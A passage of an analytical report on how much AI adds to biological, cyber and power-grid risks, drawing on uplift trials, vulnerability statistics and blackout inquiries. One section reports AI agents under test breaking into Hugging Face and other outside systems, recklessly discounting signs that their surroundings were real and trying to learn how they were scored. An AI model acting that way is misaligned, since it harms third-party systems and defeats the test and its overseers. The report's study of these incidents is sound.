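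How does this compare with Righetti's scenario? From the trial's counts, a standard calculation gives a 95% range for the difference in core success from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. The scenario needs a rise of 10 points. So mid-2025 models probably fell short of it, at least for people like these with eight weeks to learn. The participants also had a working laboratory with the materials provided, and never had to join the steps into one project, so the trial was in some ways easier than the scenario. (It was also shorter, and a patient attacker could take more than eight weeks.)

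Righetti notes that in the same year OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The trial shows that a model can far outscore experts on questions without making beginners much better in a laboratory, but it does not show that the warning was wrong. The participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any of the language models.

### How forecasters reacted

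The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% success with the internet and 27% with AI. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. The superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%, but they too expected AI to help much more than it did.

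Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Only 26 lowered their estimates, while 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The drop in the median was small given how wrong they had been about the trial, and their estimates of whether novices could make a virus fell much further. Many must have thought that the risk came mainly from something other than novices, such as accidents or trained scientists, or that later models would soon do better.

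The forecasters also said that their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a larger effect, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold increase in novices' success would little more than double the estimated risk. AI's attributable fraction would be 80% for the novices' successes and 57% for the outbreaks. By these forecasters' judgement, an AI company that reported 80% as AI's share of the danger would be overstating it.

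None of these estimates is fully independent of the others. Luca Righetti built the model, drawing on forecasting data. He was also a senior author of the trial and co-authored the first forecasting study. The studies' broadly similar baselines are therefore weaker confirmation than they appear.

### What the trial can show about later models

Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could do this work without AI. In a 2026 post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Righetti argued that the internet group's result gives future trials a baseline. New models do not make that baseline out of date, but the estimate of what AI adds is less durable. Developers released four new leading models while the trial was running, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

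Whether later models would help more depends on why the earlier ones helped so little. If laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by practice, better answers from a model might not change much. If the models simply gave bad advice, better models should help more. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out. They looked at one task that began with a choice people could make entirely at a computer. According to the notebooks, 29 members of the AI group went on to use a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) finished the task. The trial had recorded 56 members as choosing correctly, which made it seem that about four in five had failed at the practical work.

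That is an upper limit, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because people who planned badly might also have been clumsy. But it attributes a good part of the failure to the advice rather than to manual skill. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and answer badly written questions better. That is good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but we don't know how large. Before this analysis came out, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only 7% success with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

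Language models already help novices a great deal on tasks that need only a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of such tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. That number should not be used in the second stage of Righetti's model, because a person who gives four times as many right answers is not necessarily four times as likely to make a virus. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found better performance on biology questions, but that the models still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish.

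Companies have begun to test for abilities that would matter more to a trained scientist than to a novice. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory tests of OpenAI's newest models. In the first, a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the second, it tries to invent new methods for computational biology. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory project it can carry out alone, with harmless organisms. These tests measure what a model can do, but they don't show how much it adds to what people can do without it, because none of them compares people who have the model with people who don't.

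Trained users may be the larger concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). This shows that the risk is not confined to amateurs, but not how much Claude added to it, since trained scientists might have done much of the same work without it. Righetti assumes that AI doubles the share of biologists who could make a virus, from 20% to 40%. The trial provides no evidence on that assumption because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant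 laboratory techniques. Righetti wrote in the METR post that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run, and that researchers should start designing them now.

### Screening DNA orders

Screening works at the third stage of Righetti's model, where defences stop an attacker who has the skill. If better screening stopped half of the attackers who now get through, Righetti's baseline risk would fall from 0.15% to about 0.08%, and the risk in the AI scenario would fall from 1.0% to 0.5%. The reduction in percentage points would be almost seven times as large with AI as without it, even though no AI system had changed. AI's attributable fraction would remain 85%.

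This assumes that screening works equally well against attackers who use AI, which may be optimistic. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the government should test screening systems against sequences designed by AI. If AI makes dangerous sequences harder to recognise, it will worsen an existing weakness in screening as well as increase the number of people able to exploit it.

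In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with executives of American companies that make DNA, signed an open letter asking for a law to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI executives have an obvious interest in a remedy that other companies would have to carry out, but the DNA executives' own companies would be subject to the law.

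A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, will set the standards and test whether the screening works. Under the previous framework, from 2024, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The new policy comes fully into force in October 2027. NTI welcomes it but notes that it does not cover privately funded buyers and that a future president could alter it. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole market.

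DNA companies operate internationally, so rules in one country leave gaps elsewhere. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder that also supported the trial: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting the first target would not reduce the risk by 80%, since a determined attacker would look for one of the remaining suppliers. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants those suppliers to be hard to identify.

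Screening DNA orders protects against deliberate attacks whether or not the attacker uses AI, so it covers more than a safeguard on a language model does. But even complete screening would do nothing about natural outbreaks, and little about accidents in laboratories that buy their DNA legitimately. Early detection and vaccines come closer to an all-hazards defence. They act on the last two stages of Righetti's model, so they would lower the risk from every kind of attacker he considers, and they would also have helped in a natural outbreak such as the 1918 influenza pandemic.

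## Does AI create cyber risk or exploit flaws that were already there?

Cyber attacks are much better documented than deliberate epidemics. Several organisations count the software flaws that criminals use. These counts make it easier to see what AI changes, provided one knows which stage of a flaw's life cycle each count covers.

A flaw is a latent vulnerability from the day a programmer writes it, and it may go unnoticed for a long time. *Stop saying AI hacked the system* (Caruana, 2026) mentions flaws in open-source software that went unnoticed for two decades until Anthropic's Mythos models found them. A well-meaning finder reports a flaw privately to the program's maintainers, who write and publish a patch to correct it. The flaw stays dangerous on each computer until the owner installs the patch.

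| Stage | What AI does for attackers | What AI does for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Nothing directly | Checks new code before release, though AI-written code can have flaws of its own |
| Undiscovered | Searches more software at lower cost | The same |
| Found | Helps turn the flaw into a working attack | Helps confirm that the flaw is real and judge how serious it is |
| Reported | Little, while the report stays private | Writes reports faster than people can check them |
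| Patched | Helps work out from the patch what was wrong | Drafts the patch, which a maintainer still has to review |
| Patch installed | Looks for computers that still lack it | Helps test it, but the owner may still have to stop the machine |

A flaw exists before anyone finds it, but nobody can deliberately attack it until someone does. Publishing a patch lets owners fix the flaw and also shows attackers where to look, which endangers owners who are slow to install it. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes a Google analyst who thinks attackers may find it easier to use AI on flaws with published patches than to search for unknown ones.

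Defenders may have very little time to patch a published flaw before attackers use it. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. It also put vulnerable copies of the program online to see who would attack them. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were using five of the flaws within 24 hours of their being added to the public catalogue. Over 23 days the copies recorded more than 1,000 attacks, from only 12 internet addresses.

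### Twice as many flaws

The public catalogue is called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers have exploited so far in 2026 at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, about 1.8% of that year's entries. The 2026 count was therefore already 54% higher with seven weeks of the year left. Because the total number of flaws doubled, the number exploited would have doubled too if the share had stayed the same.

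Most of the increase seems to have come after June. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, only 10% more than in the six months before, while catalogue entries grew by 45%. On that evidence CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reported in July that the threat level had not changed. If the November figure counts the same thing, attackers began to exploit about 80 new flaws a month in the first half and nearly 200 a month since then. That is roughly in step with the growth of the catalogue, so the July conclusion now looks out of date. (VulnCheck may also have become better at noticing attacks.)

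Ratios like these are easily distorted. The website Zero Day Clock shows recorded and exploited flaws side by side but never divides one by the other, because more organisations may now issue catalogue numbers, which increases the number of recorded flaws without affecting the number exploited. The 1.4% also covers only flaws that somebody has caught attackers exploiting, so it doesn't show how many they could exploit.

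Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register, a technology news site, that AI-assisted searching drives most of the rise in reported flaws. Yet Garrity found only 1,061 flaws from the first half of 2026 that anyone had credited to AI, about 3% of the total. Both may be right, because finders don't have to say which tools they used and the largest searches began only in April and May. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also lists causes unrelated to AI, such as organisations clearing their backlogs and closer scrutiny of programs that nobody had examined much before.

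Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. Garrity concludes that flaws found with AI are not inherently more dangerous, which seems fair. But these figures measure only AI's contribution to discovery by people who publish what they find. If a criminal uses AI to attack a flaw that a human researcher reported, the flaw counts as an ordinary one. AI could therefore have a large effect on attacks even if attackers exploit few of the flaws credited to it.

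### Patching has not kept up

Attackers seem to be getting faster, although estimates of the change differ. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future, quoted by Carrier Management (2026), put the average time at 24 hours, down from 72. The two firms are evidently timing different things. Despite the lower median, Garrity also found that the number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication had hardly changed, at about 200 in the half-year compared with 194 and 196 in the two years before.

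Defenders have become slower at fixing software flaws. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* summarises a yearly report by the telecoms company Verizon on more than 22,000 data breaches. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of them. Organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to patch was 43 days, up from an earlier figure of 32 given in Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026). Verizon's data probably predate most of the 2026 surge, so AI is unlikely to explain much of this decline. Slow patching looks more like an old weakness that AI now makes more dangerous.

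The median time to patch, 43 days, is still shorter than the median time to attack, 80 days, but many attacks come long before the median. In the first half of 2026, 23% of exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day they were published. No owner can patch that quickly, so protection against these attacks has to come from other measures, such as limits on what an intruder can reach.

Patching faster requires choosing what to patch first. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to set their deadlines based on whether outsiders can reach the system from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to install the patch and must also check whether somebody has already broken in.

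### Does finding more flaws help?

If defenders use AI to find and repair a flaw before attackers find it, AI has removed a vulnerability. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Claude model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it repaired in all of 2025. According to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), Microsoft announced 1,415 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 100 a month before June. Microsoft can write its own patches, but its customers then have about fourteen times as many flaws to deal with.

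Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they have fared worse. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so they can find and repair flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's November count of the ledger's 7,349 entries. Only 217 flaws were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. It had yet to report 193, and the remaining entries were duplicates or withdrawn. In two months the ledger had gained 4,613 entries and 15 fixes.

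Anthropic had not replied to Poireault by the time the article appeared, but its dashboard lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched by maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this larger figure includes every flaw for which a patch has come out, whether or not the maintainer answered the report, while the 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger leaves out flaws Anthropic's partners repair in their own products. Even by Anthropic's count, only about an eighth of the reported flaws have a patch, and Anthropic warns that people may not have installed it.

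Anthropic says the limit is human review. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which the company had been able to check about 6,000. Anthropic now sends unchecked reports to some maintainers who ask for them. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program, looked at 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Six more were of low severity. According to an account on longform.social, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design patches.

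A flaw that only Anthropic and a maintainer know about is not yet much more dangerous than an undiscovered one, but the danger grows if somebody else finds it too. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, mostly because of tidier records, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) instead treats the rise as a sign that others are finding the same flaws. It also describes a case that is better evidence, in which another firm, AISLE, found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, and supplied a patch well before Anthropic reported it. If two groups of defenders can find the same flaw independently, an attacker with a similar AI system might do the same.

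### An outage without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Parametrix, an insurance firm, put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

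CrowdStrike later traced the crash to a mistake that had been in its program since February. The program supplied 20 pieces of information, but the new kind of update could call for 21. The mistake was a latent vulnerability, and the July update, the first to need the 21st piece, was the trigger. The outage was so large because of a second vulnerability, which was that many organisations ran the same program, gave it deep access to their machines and received its updates at the same moment. Banks depend on shared suppliers in much the same way.

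Neither an AI system nor an attacker caused the 2024 Windows outage, which makes it a useful baseline for claims about AI and cyber disasters. If an AI agent caused an identical outage next year, most of its size would again be due to many organisations depending on the same software, and reducing that dependence would have limited the damage in both cases. Less than 1% of the world's Windows computers crashed, which also suggests that the harm depends more on which organisations own the affected machines than on how many machines crash.

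The outage complicates the advice to patch faster. CrowdStrike's program received new data automatically so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. After the outage, the company began to release these updates in stages, which is slower. If AI-assisted attackers push companies to install updates within three days, with less testing, some of those updates will break things. AI would then have made this kind of outage more likely without being directly involved.

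### When AI agents broke in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in took hours and would probably have taken a person weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Carrier Management. OpenAI had run the models without their usual guardrails because it intended to keep them in an isolated environment. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models entered real outside systems, also during tests.

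Caruana blames the owners of the systems. He argues that the AI agents exploited existing weaknesses, as human attackers have done for decades, and that the public debate has ignored why the owners left those weaknesses open. He also faults the developers, comparing the release of poorly controlled AI to the release of a virus.

Others blame the agents' behaviour and the companies that released them, which is also California's main argument in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) supports part of each view. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged their conduct misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

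The two sides disagree more about who should have prevented the break-ins than about what happened. In Anthropic's four cases, a break-in required the misconfiguration, the reckless conduct and a weak outside system. Because each factor was necessary, each has an attributable fraction of 100% for those break-ins. Proof that one factor mattered therefore does not excuse the others, and a weak outside system does not excuse the reckless conduct that exploited it.

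The remedies differ in how much else they would prevent. Correcting the misconfiguration makes one company's tests safer. Better security at the outside system also keeps criminals out, but protects only that system. More careful conduct by the model would protect every system it can reach, including during ordinary use, when a company connects it to the internet on purpose and there may be no misconfiguration to correct. Caruana mentions an AI agent that got into a gym's systems to move somebody up the queue for a morning class.

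These incidents also weaken the comparison with human attackers. Criminals choose victims to gain something, whereas the people who put Hugging Face in danger only wanted to run a test. A baseline drawn from past crime contains few such cases. Some intruder might have found the same weaknesses later, but the July break-in would very probably not have happened without the agents.

### Is AI only speeding up an old risk?

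There is a respectable case that AI exploits flaws that were already there. The flaws are mostly old, attackers use them in familiar ways, and the share of flaws that gets exploited has not risen. Suppose that AI changes only speed, and that widely used programs contain 1,000 undiscovered flaws. Attackers discover each flaw at a rate of 1% a year and defenders at 4%. Attackers exploit the flaws they find first, and defenders repair the rest. In the long run, attackers exploit 200 of them. If AI makes both sides ten times as fast, the total is still 200, but attackers exploit 79 in the first year instead of 10, as many as they would otherwise have exploited in a decade.

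That is already more than a change in timing if hospitals, insurers and police can cope with 10 serious attacks a year but not 79. The example also understates the risk because it assumes defenders are finished once they find a flaw, when they still have to check it, write a patch and get people to install it. Suppose AI makes attackers ten times as fast but makes the whole process of finding and fixing flaws only twice as fast. Attackers then reach 556 of the 1,000 flaws first. AI's attributable fraction for those attacks is 64%, even though all the flaws existed before AI.

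That figure depends entirely on the gap between the two speeds, which nobody has measured. The example also ignores the new flaws that AI is adding. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, nearly 6% of the total.

The cost of an attack matters as well as its speed. Caruana argues that automation makes it worthwhile to attack a small firm for a few hundred dollars. If an attack costs a criminal $2,000 in labour and brings in $500, the firm is safe however bad its software is. If the cost falls to $50, the firm becomes a target. The vulnerability hasn't changed, but the high cost of an attack used to protect the firm without its knowing.

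Attackers also adapt, unlike faulty updates and kitchen fires. Correcting CrowdStrike's mistake ended that particular danger, but an attacker who finds one way closed tries another. A company might have ten separate flaws, each of which gives an attacker an even chance of getting in. An attacker who tries only one succeeds half the time, and closing that flaw stops them. An attacker who tries all ten succeeds 99.9% of the time, and closing one flaw reduces this only to 99.8%. The company has to close nine of the ten before the chance falls to a half. AI reduces the patience and skill needed to try them all.

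For the same reason, defenders would not be safe if they repaired only the 1.4% of flaws that attackers exploit. Attackers chose these flaws while easier or equally good ones were available. If every company repaired only the exploited flaws, attackers would turn to some of the other 98.6%, or to companies that patch more slowly.

### A delay of six or seven months

Attackers can also switch to another AI system. If a company keeps a dangerous model private, attackers can wait for a similar one that they can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated in October that this wait is six to seven months. Rival companies may release something similar even sooner. Restricting one model therefore delays a trigger but does not remove it.

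If a new AI ability made 100 more attacks succeed each month, it would add 6,000 successful attacks over five years. If a company's restriction delayed this by six and a half months, it would prevent 650 of them, or about 11%. A company that claimed to have prevented all 6,000 would be assuming that nobody else would ever catch up.

But the delay is worth more than 11% if defenders use it to repair the flaws the later model would find, and Project Glasswing is a rough test of whether they can. Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos on 7 April 2026. If Epoch AI's estimate holds for that model, open-weight models would have reached its level by about early November. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and more than 31,000 of the 37,966 possible flaws on Anthropic's list had not been reviewed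 by an outside firm. A longer delay would do more good if there were also more people to check the reports and write the patches.

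## What part does AI play in the risk of large blackouts?

A power grid stores very little of the electricity it carries, so power stations have to generate it at the moment customers use it. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe, rises if they generate too much and falls if they generate too little. Voltage also has to stay within limits, because low voltage can make the system collapse and high voltage can cause dangerous arcs.

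Automatic devices disconnect a line, a generator or a customer when conditions go out of range. This protects the equipment but can strain the rest of the grid. When a line disconnects, the power it was carrying moves at once to the remaining lines, and any line that this overloads disconnects too. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single important line or generator. A large blackout usually needs several failures close together, or one failure in a grid that was already weak. Neither of the two blackouts described next needed AI.

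### Trees and a silent alarm

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, and some places had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to northern Ohio, where the company FirstEnergy lost three major lines within 36 minutes. Each line touched a tree that had grown too tall beneath it. The lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits, so none was overloaded.

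FirstEnergy's operators did not notice, because their alarm software had stalled about 50 minutes before the first of these lines failed. Computer staff restarted the machine it ran on but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again. People at neighbouring companies and at one of FirstEnergy's nuclear plants telephoned about odd readings, but the operators trusted their screens. The regional coordinator might have warned them, but its monitoring program was not working properly either. An engineer there had switched off the program's automatic timer to correct an error, then gone to lunch and forgotten to switch it back on.

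The triggers were the power lines' contacts with trees. The vulnerabilities were the uncut trees, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of how close its network was to instability, and the failed alarm. The alarm counts as a vulnerability because, although it failed only that afternoon, it did so before the first of the three lines went out of service. The alarm failure could not have caused a blackout alone, since the same software had failed before without one.

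Just before 4:06 pm a protective relay disconnected another large line, although nothing had touched the line. The relay reacted to high current and low voltage, which can indicate a distant short circuit but this time came from an overload. Thirteen other important lines disconnected in the same way within five minutes, and by 4:13 pm more than 508 generating units had shut down. The Task Force concluded that these relays greatly widened the blackout and sped it up, but did not cause it. With slower relays, operators might have had between 15 minutes and an hour to recognise the problem and cut off some customers in Ohio to keep the power on for the rest.

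Another line in Ohio had hit a tree earlier the same afternoon. Investigators simulated its loss and found no significant effect on FirstEnergy's network. The loss mattered only because it helped to disable the coordinator's monitoring program. The same kind of trigger therefore had very different effects depending on what else was wrong.

### Too much voltage

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

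Power stations help to hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that moves back and forth without doing useful work. At 12:32:57 a transformer disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation in Granada. That was only about 1.4% of the load Spain later lost, but the generators had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose. This made other generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further. Within 24 seconds all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but this didn't help, because cutting off customers relieves a shortage of power and tends to push voltage up.

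The panel found weaknesses throughout Spain's control of voltage:

- Spain's upper limit on its 400-kilovolt lines was 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. This left little margin before generators began to disconnect.
- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.
- Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required, and paid no penalty for it.
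- Staff had to connect reactors, which also absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of the reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

The trigger is harder to identify than in 2003. The loss in Granada is the obvious candidate, but operators' earlier measures to calm oscillations in the grid had also raised the voltage. ENTSO-E's president called the blackout "a perfect storm of multiple factors", Euronews (2026) reported. The findings give limited support to people who blamed Spain's reliance on renewable energy. Renewable plants did fail to control voltage, but this was because of how they were set up, and conventional plants fell short too. ENTSO-E's president had said in October 2025 that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia.

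### Data centres that disconnect together

AI could add to the risk of blackouts through data centres' electricity use, attacks on the computers that control the grid, and mistakes by AI systems that help run the grid. The evidence is strongest for data centres.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces rules for the companies that run the grid, investigated an event on 10 July 2024. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* gives the location only as the eastern grid, but Stradford (2025), writing for a consultancy, names Virginia. A lightning arrestor failed on a transmission line, and automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, which is normal practice because most faults are temporary. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for at most 66 milliseconds each time.

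About 1,500 megawatts of data centre load then left the grid because the data centres' own equipment, not an electricity company, switched them to backup power. Many of them used a rule that typically keeps a data centre on backup after three voltage dips within a minute, until somebody reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts dropped off and did not return for hours.

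The sudden loss of so much demand pushed the frequency up to 60.047 cycles a second and the voltage to 7% above normal. NERC judged that neither was dangerous, though operators had to bring the voltage down. It was more concerned about the size of the loss, because engineers designed the grid to survive suddenly losing large power stations but not large customers.

The failed arrestor was the trigger, and the counting rule, which many sites shared, was the vulnerability. The repeated attempts to reconnect the line amplified the disturbance. By NERC's timings, no minute contained more than four dips, so a threshold of five instead of three would probably have kept most of the 1,260 megawatts connected. Trying to reconnect the line only once would probably have done the same, since there would have been only two dips. But with only one attempt allowed, some lines with temporary faults would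 stay out of service for longer.

A similar event, twice the size, occurred on 22 July 2026. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, reports that data centres using more than 3,000 megawatts disconnected from PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and many nearby states, after a fault on one line. This was about 3% of demand, and PJM reported no effect on reliability. Savalia blames designs that companies copied from one site to the next, which make thousands of devices respond to the same voltage dip in the same way. Each data centre disconnects to protect itself, so the grid loses all of them at once.

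### How much of this is AI?

NERC identified the load that disconnected in 2024 as data centres, but did not say how much of it was running AI. Much of it was presumably doing older kinds of work, such as storing files and running websites, so AI's share is unknown and may have been small. NERC also noted similar disconnections by cryptocurrency mines and by oil and gas sites.

But AI's share of demand is growing. Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of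 the increase. Their part of the increase would be almost two fifths of all data centre demand in 2030, not counting the AI that was already running in 2025. The agency also expects equipment shortages and grid connection delays to hold growth back. The projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support, and companies will not build all of them.

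The risk of blackouts depends more on how many data centres share one part of the grid and how they respond to a fault than on their total yearly electricity use. Suppose a regional grid can survive the sudden loss of 5,000 megawatts of demand, and its data centres use 3,000 megawatts for AI and 3,000 for everything else. If a fault disconnects them all, the grid fails. It would have survived without the AI load, so AI's attributable fraction for that blackout is 100%, even though AI uses half the power. The attributable fraction for the non-AI load is also 100%, for the same reason. New settings that kept one data centre in five connected would also have saved the grid, whatever the computers were doing.

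Growing demand can also weaken a grid more slowly. According to Construction Owners, NERC expects peak summer demand to rise by 24% over the next decade, mostly because of data centres. If companies don't build enough lines and power stations to match, operators will have less spare capacity when something fails. The Task Force gave a similar warning in 2004, saying that ordinary growth in demand had left operators with fewer options and less time to deal with the unexpected.

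### Connection rules and equipment settings

NERC's rules were voluntary in 2003. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make them compulsory, which Congress did in 2005. The rules now bind the companies that run the grid but not data centres, which are customers. In September 2025 NERC asked grid companies how they dealt with large loads and found that they generally lacked adequate procedures. NERC (2026) also admits that planning studies had not predicted the losses of load.

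On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a "Level 3" alert, only the third in its history according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. The text of the alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), asks grid companies to take seven actions, which include:

- collecting data centres' protection settings and using them in computer models of the grid;
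- working out which faults could make many data centres disconnect, and how much demand would disappear;
- testing new sites, where possible, with the voltage 10% above and 10% below normal while the computers are running;
- working with data centres to improve "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance;
- installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication with data centres.

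Grid companies had to reply by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for failing to carry out the actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) sets December 2026 as the target for adopting a first binding standard for large computing loads. The draft criteria would require a site to register with NERC if it draws at least 20 megawatts from a high-voltage line and has more than about 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Power Magazine reports that the US energy regulator has ordered NERC to file its standards by 31 December, and that Texas brought in its own ride-through requirements on 1 August.

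Safeguards inside an AI model do not reduce this risk, because a data centre running a model that refuses every dangerous request will disconnect at the same voltage as any other. An AI company can reduce the risk only as the owner or tenant of a data centre, by changing the settings of its equipment or replacing the equipment, which may be expensive. Savalia wants the industry to help write the settings, but concedes that some existing sites cannot ride through a disturbance at all.

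The draft rules apply to both cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres, so regulators do not need to know AI's share of the load before they act. NERC does distinguish between uses in one respect, asking planners to find out whether a site trains AI models, runs finished ones or does something else, and to review the site again if its use changes significantly. NERC has seen large loads swing within seconds, too fast for operators to respond. But even perfect ride-through at every data centre would not have prevented the blackouts of 2003 and 2025, which started with trees and generators.

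### Attackers and control rooms

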